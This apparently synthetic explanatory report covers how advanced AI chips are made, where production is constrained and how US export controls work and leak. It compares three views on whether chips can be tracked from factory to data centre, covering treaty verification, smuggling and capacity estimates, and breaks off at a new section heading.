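# Can the production of advanced chips be tracked from factory to data centre, and where do export controls leak?

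## How AI chips are made and controlled

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and the Ascend series from China's Huawei, are processors built to train or run large artificial intelligence models. Developers of the most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips working together, so a country's supply of them gives a rough idea of what AI it can build. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's supply. These laws require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries, firms or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

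Enforcing these controls, or a future international agreement to limit AI, would require some knowledge of how many advanced chips factories make, who receives them and where they end up. Counting the chips made is fairly easy because very few factories can make them. Tracking finished chips is harder because they are small, valuable and easy to resell. In this report, a leak is any route, legal or illegal, by which chips or the means of making them avoid being counted or controlled.

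### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100 chip goes through most of the important stages of production. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory. Its engineers describe the circuits in specialised software and fit them to one manufacturing process, using technical data that the factory supplies. This work takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), which also cites estimates from that year that Nvidia had 80 to 95% of the AI chip market. AMD sells competing chips, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres.

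Nvidia sends the finished design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry for the H100 is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, a plate that works like a stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and other machines etch away the material under the gaps. The factory repeats this cycle for each layer, first to form the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) and then to add the metal wiring that connects them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps.

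Lithography, the printing step, largely determines how fine the circuits can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints finer features in fewer steps than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, but a factory without them can print some of the same fine features by exposing the same layer several times with DUV.

Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (7, 5, 3 and so on) that no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip. The H100 belongs to the 5-nanometre family. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's AI computing power, puts TSMC's share of manufacturing on advanced processes at roughly 90%. Samsung and Intel also run such processes. China's leading foundry, SMIC, reached volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2023, about five years after TSMC.

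A finished wafer is tested and cut into dies, each of which is one chip. A wafer holds dozens of AI processor dies, but some do not work. The share that work, called the yield, varies widely. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports of 10 to 20% for Samsung's first 3-nanometre process and 60 to 80% for TSMC's. Someone who knew how many wafers each factory had processed, but assumed the same yield for both, could be wrong about the number of working dies by a factor of three or more.

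The logic die does the arithmetic and keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another right beside the processor. An H100 has five or six of these stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% to 63% of component costs over 2024 and 2025, while the logic die stayed at around 13 or 14%. Newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200.

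Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory stacks into one working chip. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the die and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that holds the wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. A failed attempt at this step can ruin a good die and the expensive memory attached to it.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates, the logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished product is sold, and the die enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. An auditor who compared wafers and chip sales from the same quarter would therefore find a mismatch even if nothing had gone missing.

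The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board to make an accelerator, about the size of a long hardcover book. Server manufacturers typically put four to eight accelerators into a server, along with ordinary processors, networking parts and cooling. The server is about the size of two carry-on suitcases. Recent systems are much larger. Nvidia's annual report of February 2026 describes a Blackwell system that connects 72 AI processors and 36 ordinary ones in a single liquid-cooled design.

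Only a few companies handle an H100 before it goes on sale, but more can be involved afterwards. Nvidia's accelerators can go directly to a user, to a distributor, or to a server manufacturer that sells the complete machine to somebody else. The last buyer may install the servers in its own data centre or in space rented from another company. If the buyer is a cloud provider, the chips' users are its customers, who may be in a different country.

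### Where production is constrained

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the remaining logic went into products such as smartphones, PCs and networking equipment.

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025, and that logic was a softer one. To make twice as many chips that year, the four companies would have needed about a quarter of the world's advanced logic, which they could have got by outbidding phone makers for existing production. But they were already buying nearly all the packaging and memory, so they would have needed new production lines for both, which take much longer to arrange than a higher bid.

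These estimates are fairly indirect. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' reports, and it estimates the number of chips largely from company revenues and assumed prices. A later version, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), gives slightly different figures, with the four designers taking about 80 to 85% of CoWoS after TSMC expanded it and about 11% of advanced logic. The gap between the packaging and logic shares is far too wide for errors of that size to matter. A more serious limitation is that the four designers are all American. Epoch AI does not track Huawei or other Chinese designers, so the shares are little help in explaining what holds back production inside China.

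The tightest constraint has also moved. According to Epoch AI, it was packaging from late 2024 to early 2025 and has been memory since then, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. The supply of logic wafers is tightening too. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that AI-related wafers make up just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis projects 86% for 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with the 12%, which also covers the 5-nanometre family and includes only four designers. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that the cloud companies his customers supply told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

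Almost all CoWoS and HBM goes into AI chips, so a record of CoWoS and HBM production is close to a record of AI chip production. A record of advanced wafers would have been much less informative in 2025, when about seven in eight were used for something else. Wafer counts should become more useful as AI chips take up more of the newest production lines.

### Capacity, output and stock

Claims about how many chips a country "has" or "makes" can refer to production capacity, output or stock. Production capacity is the most a factory could make in a given period, which the industry usually states in wafer starts per month. Output is the amount the factory actually made in that period. Stock is the number of chips that exist at a given moment.

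A chip factory's capacity is the number of wafers its machines can start, for example 10,000 a month. If orders are low, it might start only 7,000. With 60 dies on each wafer and half of them working, its output is then 210,000 working dies a month, or about 2.5 million a year. The stock after a year is those 2.5 million plus any that existed before, minus any that have since broken or been scrapped. A country's stock also includes the chips it has imported.

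Mixing these up leads to errors. CoWoS capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the industry reports that Epoch AI uses. Multiplying the second figure by twelve would badly overstate what TSMC packaged during 2025, since capacity was lower for most of the year. Sales figures can understate output. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was holding roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Those chips were part of Nvidia's output and of the world's stock, but they had not been counted as sales or installed in data centres.

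Analysts often count different types of chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same total computing speed. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent because it computes about as fast as an H100, even though it has more memory. The unit ignores memory, which can matter a great deal for running large AI models.

Governments have different uses for each quantity. To deny a rival military computing power, they need to know its capacity, because withholding finished chips achieves little against a country that can make plenty of its own. Khan (2021) set out an influential version of this strategy in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, arguing that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on imported chips by withholding the chokepoints, which are the machines, materials and software that only they could supply. They could then block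 particular uses, such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance, but Khan wanted them to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use. In 2022 the United States went well beyond that by requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China as a whole.

A government enforcing export law mainly needs to know how many chips are made and where each shipment went. For example, the current US rule on H200 sales limits shipments to China to half the volume sold in the United States, so enforcing it requires counting both.

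Verifying an AI agreement would probably be the most demanding use of chip tracking. If two countries agreed to cap the computing power each could devote to AI, inspectors would have to work out how many chips each side had, including those made years before the agreement. They would also want to know each side's chip-making capacity, which determines how quickly it could build a new stock if it decided to cheat.

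### Licences, lists and the reach of US law

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. BIS publishes its policy for judging applications, and that policy matters as much as the requirement to have a licence. BIS nearly always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", while an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case review". The law also applies to goods after they leave the United States. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out the legal basis, a 2018 statute that covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

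Some licence requirements depend on the destination and others on the buyer. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there, even if the chips are going to Malaysia or Germany. BIS restated this requirement in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

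The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to sell them controlled goods needs a licence. Huawei and the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads are on the list, and licence applications for sales to all three face a presumption of denial. The list identifies companies by name, but names are easy to change, and a listed company can buy through an unlisted affiliate. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it suspended the rule that November and has now prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

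Neither tool would accomplish much if it applied only to goods made in America, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US law to foreign-made items if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making them. Advanced foundries all depend on American tools, so BIS can forbid TSMC to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer even if the chip never enters the United States. Biren relied on a foreign foundry for its BR100 chip until the October 2022 controls cut off its access. Controlling chipmaking machines required cooperation from other governments, because Japanese and Dutch companies dominate crucial parts of that market. After months of negotiation with Washington, Japan and the Netherlands announced their own equipment controls in May and June 2023.

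The American rules have changed almost every year, in part because companies adapted to them. After the first set, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, slightly weakened versions of its best chips that fell just below the legal threshold. The next set covered them as well, one of several loopholes that BIS said it was closing, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) summarises. The main steps are these:

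- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, along with chipmaking equipment and design software.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightens the threshold and adds more countries.
- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.
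- January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for foundries and packaging firms on the advanced chips they handle. In the same week BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, lays out a worldwide licensing system.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
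- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves sales of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, requires licences for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

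## Three views on whether chip production can be tracked

Most researchers, officials and critics hold one of three views on how much anyone can know about or control AI chips after they leave the factory. People who design international AI agreements tend to think inspectors could account for every new AI chip, because so few factories can make them. Most American defenders of export controls neither expect a complete account nor think they need one, since a control that leaks still leaves China with fewer chips than it wants. Critics of the controls expect China to buy, smuggle or make the chips it needs anyway, and some think the restrictions help Chinese chipmakers grow.

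### The case that inspectors could track every new chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early version of the argument, proposing a way for governments to check whether anyone had trained a large AI model in breach of an agreed rule. Each chip would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would read the logs of a random sample. The sample is only useful if the inspectors know how many chips the owner has. An owner with 10,000 declared chips and 10,000 secret ones could do the forbidden training on the secret ones and pass every inspection. Shavit therefore proposed a directory of who owns every AI chip, to be started at the factories.

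In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and he thought that monitoring their production lines would give a fairly reliable total for world production. A chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each item, would cover the later steps, and the last recorded holder would have to account for any missing wafers or dies. He modelled this on nuclear inspection. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries stick to the peaceful use.

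Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why chips are easier to track and control than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are hard to miss, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Chips can also be counted and their speed measured, and very few companies supply them. Data and algorithms don't have these advantages to the same degree, because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost.

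Later authors turned the idea into treaty proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advised governments to follow chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. One reason was that a country could spread a large training run over many small sites. Another was that more than 80% of data-centre power served work other than AI, so inspecting every data centre would intrude on many sites that might have no AI chips, including classified government networks.

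The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. Under Article VI of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body would monitor new AI chips from the making of the memory and logic dies until their installation in a declared facility. The most confident recent statement comes from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, who expect that such a system would be technically sufficient today to keep new chips out of unmonitored hands. Put together, the argument runs like this:

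1. A handful of companies make the EUV machines, advanced logic, packaging and high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips depend on.
2. Inspectors can count what so few plants produce.
3. Each chip can carry a permanent identity, and a record of its holders can follow it from the factory to a data centre.
4. Nobody can build a second supply chain in secret, because a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complicated to hide.
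5. Where inspectors cannot track production, governments can halt it.
6. Governments can therefore keep every new AI chip under monitoring.

The first premise is well supported. Epoch AI's figures on memory and packaging also support it, at least for the American designers that it covers. The fourth is true only of covert factories, which are what Koopmanschap and Barten are discussing. China's foundries are not covert. SMIC is known to make chips for Huawei, but no foreign inspector counts them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips" and still call monitoring quite feasible. Their conclusion depends on China being a founding member of their imagined treaty and having agreed to open its factories. If China stayed out, the count would miss the chips it made for itself.

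The argument depends on being able to halt production as a fallback. If inspectors lose track of a plant's output, the plant stops making AI chips, so no more go untracked. This is technically simple because there are only a handful of plants in the world. It is much harder politically, since a government has to order a company to stop making chips that the largest technology firms are waiting to buy. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and note that these may cause trouble before the technical limits do. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is probably the hardest part of any such treaty.

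Others in this camp are fairly open about how much they assume. Scher and Thiergart imagine political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but shared by all the major powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system to trace chips, components and users. It describes what governments would have to build if they wanted to pause AI development, without assuming that the political will exists. The major powers could therefore probably track new chips if they all wanted to, which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone can track them now.

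It also covers only new chips. Shavit warned in 2023 that owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock of leading AI chips at about 20 million. They are far less confident about finding hidden chips than about tracking future ones.

### The case for controls that leak

David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, argued for tighter export controls before a Senate committee in June 2026. In his testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he called computing power "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race". He did not claim that the United States could account for every chip. Much of the testimony is a list of leaks, including smuggling, the renting of chips abroad, purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries,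 and large sales of chipmaking machines. He thinks the controls have worked despite these leaks, which he wants Congress to close.

People who hold this view reason roughly as follows:

1. The best AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, so a country with much less of it will fall behind.
2. The United States and its allies make far more AI chips than China does, and better ones.
3. China cannot close the gap soon without foreign chips or foreign chipmaking machines.
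4. Each restriction costs China time, money or quantity, even when some goods get through.
5. The worst leaks have known causes that governments can fix.
6. The United States should therefore keep the controls and tighten them, even though it will never have a complete count.

For the second premise, Feith relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. The comparison leaves out chips from designers other than Huawei, China's largest, and those that China imports, smuggles or rents, so it is a poor guide to how many China can get. But even if Huawei made five times the top of that range, American production would still be more than eight times larger.

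Chinese developers' behaviour supports the third premise. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist found that only two of 22 notable Chinese AI models with known training hardware had used Chinese chips. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Their count stops in early 2025, and Huawei has released new chips since. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint.

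The fourth premise explains why people in this camp tolerate leaks. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas writes that the controls were never meant to be a perfect embargo. He expects that China can, for now, build clusters as large as the leading American ones by combining smuggled chips, chips weakened for export and its own chips. He thinks this approach will fail once a single AI model needs millions of chips, which he expects by around 2030 if the growth in training continues.

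Harithas also gives a reason to be careful with national totals like Feith's. He argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to compete, and a government that can direct resources may be able to arrange that with a much smaller supply than the United States has. If he is right, China could build a model about as good as the best American one even if the United States had far more chips in total. The controls would then matter most once training reaches the larger scale he expects later, and less if better algorithms kept that scale down.

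Export controls seem to leak partly because smuggling is profitable and enforcement has little money. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Grunewald and Fist recommend a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers, better checks by sellers, and software that lets an owner prove that a chip is outside China. They argue that the larger budget would probably pay for itself in fines.

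The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party focuses on chipmaking equipment. It argues in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that this equipment is a crucial chokepoint and that China still depends on foreign suppliers for it. Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. This was possible partly because American, Japanese and Dutch rules differed, which let non-American suppliers sell to some Chinese firms that American suppliers could not. The committee also found that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, to China in 2024, because the restrictions covered only particular Chinese chipmakers. The committee wants bans that cover the whole country instead.

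Governments have not always fixed the leaks they understood, however. The United States blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. It also extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies but, according to Feith, suspended the extension after Beijing threatened retaliation. In both cases the government knew what it was letting through. The BIS rule of November 2026 that Morrison Foerster describes has since addressed one of Feith's complaints by covering data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Governments can probably fix the leaks, but whether they will depends on what they are willing to give up in trade and diplomacy.

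### The case that controls cannot hold

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, published a short statement of the opposing case in April 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Other critics add that the controls strengthen China's chipmakers, and the combined argument is this:

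1. Demand for AI chips is so strong that brokers and resellers will keep finding ways around the rules.
2. Developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models.
3. The benefits of AI go to countries that put it to use widely, and smaller models on ordinary chips are often good enough for that.
4. Cutting off foreign chips gives Chinese companies and their government a stronger reason to develop replacements.
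5. The controls therefore cannot stop China from developing advanced AI, and they may cost the United States the influence that it gets from China's dependence.

The main example for the second premise is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose openly released models competed with American ones at a much lower price. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data (training text generated by other models), but also accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. These claims are compatible. DeepSeek shows that a company short of chips can build a very good model, but nobody can observe what it would have built with more chips. American developers can also use efficient algorithms, and they have more chips to run them on.

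Chatham House wants to add to the export controls, not end them. Its proposed measures include limits on the computing power anyone may use for training and checks on who uses the most advanced systems through the cloud. Both would require knowing where large numbers of chips are and who is using them. If the chips have disappeared into a grey market, a limit on training is no easier to enforce than a ban on exports.

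The claim about China's own industry is not new, and some who made it did not oppose controls as such. In 2021, Khan proposed continuing to sell China chips for peaceful uses to keep it dependent. Sastry and colleagues report a related complaint from 2023, that Washington acted too early and should have kept China relying on supply chains run by democracies. After Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip that year, more people began to worry that the controls were speeding up China's chip industry. Chip manufacturers were among the sharpest critics because they did a lot of business in China.

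CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites some evidence of that kind. China's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years, largely through investment by ChangXin Memory. Huawei was removing American hardware and software from its personal computers, and in 2025 Alibaba released a processor based on a chip architecture that American restrictions do not easily reach. All of this happened under American restrictions, but that does not show that the restrictions caused it, since China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before October 2022.

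Feith also argues that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, and that selling it more technology would only help it get there. He points out that China came to dominate or supply for itself high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones, none of which faced comparable American controls. This is a good reply to the claim that controls created China's ambition, but a weaker one to the claim that they increased its effort, because a Chinese AI company that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have little reason to put up with Huawei's.

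The commercial version of the critics' case is that American companies should sell to China in order to set the standard there. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, by the conservative think tank American Compass, summarises the argument as a warning that Chinese firms will quickly develop alternatives if American firms stay out. It replies that China lets foreign companies in only until it has learned what it needs from them. Nvidia's experience with the H200 gives some support to that reply. Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to China, yet none had arrived by April 2026. Feith thinks Chinese officials may have been holding purchases back, partly to make domestic companies use Huawei. If so, Beijing can reduce China's dependence on American chips on its own, and American sales cannot guarantee that the dependence will last.

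Supporters and critics of the controls also interpret smuggling in opposite ways. Chatham House takes it as evidence that the rules are failing, while Feith takes it as evidence that they hurt Chinese buyers, because nobody would pay smugglers for something easy to get. Smuggling alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it shows that legal supply falls short of demand but not how much of the shortfall smugglers make up. Prices inside China would be more informative, since a serious shortage should make chips expensive there. A *Financial Times* report from September 2024, cited by CNAS, is headlined "Nvidia's AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US". That fits poorly with a severe shortage at the time, although one report from 2024 is weak evidence about conditions now.

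### Tracking with and without the other side's help

Treaty designers and defenders of export controls can both be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. A treaty provides for inspections, and Shavit stresses that his scheme depends on the continuing consent of the inspected country, as nuclear arms control does. Each side would accept inspections because it could inspect the other. Chinese inspectors would therefore see inside American data centres, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead and the risk of exposing secrets among the drawbacks of their proposal. Export controls are imposed without China's consent, so they give the United States no right to inspect Chinese factories or data centres.

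The difference is clearest at two foundries, TSMC and SMIC. TSMC is in Taiwan and depends on American technology, so the United States and its partners can demand records of the AI chips it makes without China's consent. Once TSMC's customers have sold the chips, tracking depends on the authorities in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, and it ends at the Chinese border. SMIC is in China, so without Chinese consent outsiders have to estimate its output from the machines it has bought and the products that appear on the market. CSIS's Harithas expects China to conceal its capacity and yields, and thinks Washington might learn of a major advance one or two years late. Under a treaty, inspectors could visit SMIC's plant and count its output.

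Export controls can also tolerate more missing chips than a treaty can. If 100,000 H100s went missing, an export control meant to keep China well behind a country with millions of such chips would still largely achieve its purpose. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and the missing chips would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating vastly harder, for example by making a secret training run take more than 100 times as long.

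Export controls can make a later treaty easier or harder. Scher and Thiergart point out that controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections. They suggest that the United States might not need a treaty, at least in the short term, if strong controls and very good security preserved its lead. But if the critics are right that controls encourage China to build a complete supply chain of its own, the world's chip production becomes less concentrated, and concentration is the treaty designers' first premise. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country could join the treaty, buy chipmaking machines, build up an industry and then leave. Their draft therefore allows sales of machines only if every member of the treaty's executive council agrees, while it presumes approval for sales of chips between members.

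Critics of the controls ask whether restricting chips gives the United States what it wants from its competition with China, and over what period. A person could consistently believe that a treaty could track new chips, that the controls are slowing Chinese AI companies this year, and that the same controls will leave China with a stronger chip industry in ten years.

### Disputed facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much trade or privacy to give up for security. Much of it, however, turns on facts that evidence could settle, at least in part:

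- Treaty designers think that inspectors could count a factory's output reliably, while outsiders studying China have to work from estimates that its government may be trying to distort.
- Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, but China has legally bought so many machines that it may not need a secret one.
- A chain of custody assumes that dies, memory and unfinished chips will not disappear between one factory and the next.
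- Defenders of the controls think that smuggling takes away part of the American advantage, and critics think that it defeats the policy, while estimates for 2024 run from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.
- Feith believes that rented computing power gives China most of the strategic benefit of owning chips, which would make a record of where the chips are a poor guide to who is using them.
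- Supporters of registries and location checks expect them to work even when a chip's owner would prefer to hide it, and nobody has yet tested that on a large scale against a determined government.
- Chatham House expects better algorithms to make chips less important, while Feith and Harithas expect the most advanced AI to keep needing more of them.
- Critics think that the controls have made China's chip industry grow faster than it would have done anyway, and Feith thinks that they have held it back.

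## How well factory capacity can be measured

The treaty proposals rely on inspectors being able to count what a chip factory makes. No inspectors do this today, so outsiders estimate production from commercial databases, company accounts and leaks to the press. Independent full-year estimates for TSMC and its American customers are usually within about 20% of each other, but published estimates for Huawei in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000 AI chips.

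### What a wafer figure leaves out

*The chip landscape*, the first analysis from a factory database that the OECD is building, defines wafer starts per month as the maximum number of silicon wafers a factory can process in a month. This measure doesn't distinguish between wafers used for AI processors and wafers used for washing machine chips. It also doesn't account for yield or die size, so a factory that gets 20 working dies from each wafer can have the same measured capacity as one that gets 2,000.

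The OECD converts all capacity into 8-inch (200-millimetre) wafers, an older size. Advanced factories use 300-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so 10,000 wafer starts at a TSMC plant become 22,500 in the OECD's figures. Anyone who read that figure as 300-millimetre wafers would overstate the plant's capacity by a factor of 2.25.

The database covers 1,433 factories, of which 1,326 are already producing chips. Most of the data comes from SEMI, an industry association, and TechInsights, a research firm. The OECD compared their lists of the manufacturing processes at Samsung's foundry business with Samsung's own list:

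| Source | Processes listed for Samsung's foundry business (nanometres) |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

Only two processes, 3 and 28 nanometres, appear on all three lists. SEMI has no entry for 4, 5 or 7 nanometres, which foundries have used to make most AI chips. The TechInsights data is about a year older than SEMI's, which may explain some of the differences but surely not all. For GlobalFoundries, an American company, SEMI omits three processes that the company lists and includes two that it doesn't, one of which is a 9-nanometre process, finer than any the company lists.

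One cause is that SEMI gives each factory a single process, often the finest available there, while TechInsights gives a range with rough shares. SEMI might therefore record a whole factory as 40-nanometre when TechInsights divides it between 40, 65, 90 and 130 nanometres. The OECD points out that SEMI's method tends to overstate capacity for the finest process in each factory.

The OECD expects the opposite error for China, where actual capacity is probably higher than the database shows. Chinese companies have little reason to be open about their capacity, and data providers have sometimes added investments in Chinese factories only after the press reported them. Factories may also be labelled with the wrong process. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that SMIC describes new plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28-nanometre sites, but evidence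 suggests they are working on much finer processes. If he is right, a database that accepted SMIC's description would put some of China's most important capacity in the wrong category.

The OECD gives no error range for its capacity figures because they are largely educated guesses by people in the industry, and a confidence interval around a guess would mean little. It also publishes totals by economy, not by factory, to respect its agreements with data providers, so outsiders cannot check individual plants. It may later add data on packaging, testing and chipmaking equipment. Packaging data would help most with AI chips, because they use nearly all advanced packaging but only a small share of the world's wafers.

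### From wafers to chips

Turning capacity into a number of working dies takes one multiplication:

Good dies per year = wafer starts per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield × share of capacity used

Suppose a factory runs at its full capacity of 10,000 wafer starts a month. About 63 dies of 814 square millimetres, the size of the H100's, fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so the factory prints about 7.6 million of them a year. At a yield of 30%, about 2.3 million work, and at 60%, about 4.5 million.

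That is still not a number of AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips each combine two large dies, which halves the total. Each chip also needs memory. If a chip takes eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the company can buy only 8 million stacks, it can finish 1 million chips and no more:

| | 30% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies | 2.3 million | 4.5 million |
| Chips with two dies each | 1.1 million | 2.3 million |
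| The same chips with memory for only 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

In the last row, an analyst who knew the memory supply could ignore the factory's yield, at least for that year. But at 60% yield, the company would also have about 2.5 million working dies left over that a count of finished chips would miss. It could turn them into chips quickly if more memory arrived.

When memory is plentiful, yield is usually the largest unknown. It depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly and any defect ruins a die, then yield = e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei, a production line that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. A press report that a foundry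 "has reached 70% yield" is therefore nearly useless for estimating how many AI chips it makes, unless the report also gives the die size.

The formula underestimates yield for many chips because designers include spare components. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that a defect in an Nvidia chip will usually only slow the chip down or disable a redundant component. Yield therefore depends partly on what the customer will accept, because a die that fails as a top model may still be good enough to sell as a cheaper one.

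The share of capacity in use is currently a much smaller source of uncertainty than yield. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, so the rate for its 7-nanometre lines could be higher or lower. Still, going from 94% to 100% of capacity would change chip output far less than going from a 30% to a 60% yield.

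### Inferring production from company accounts

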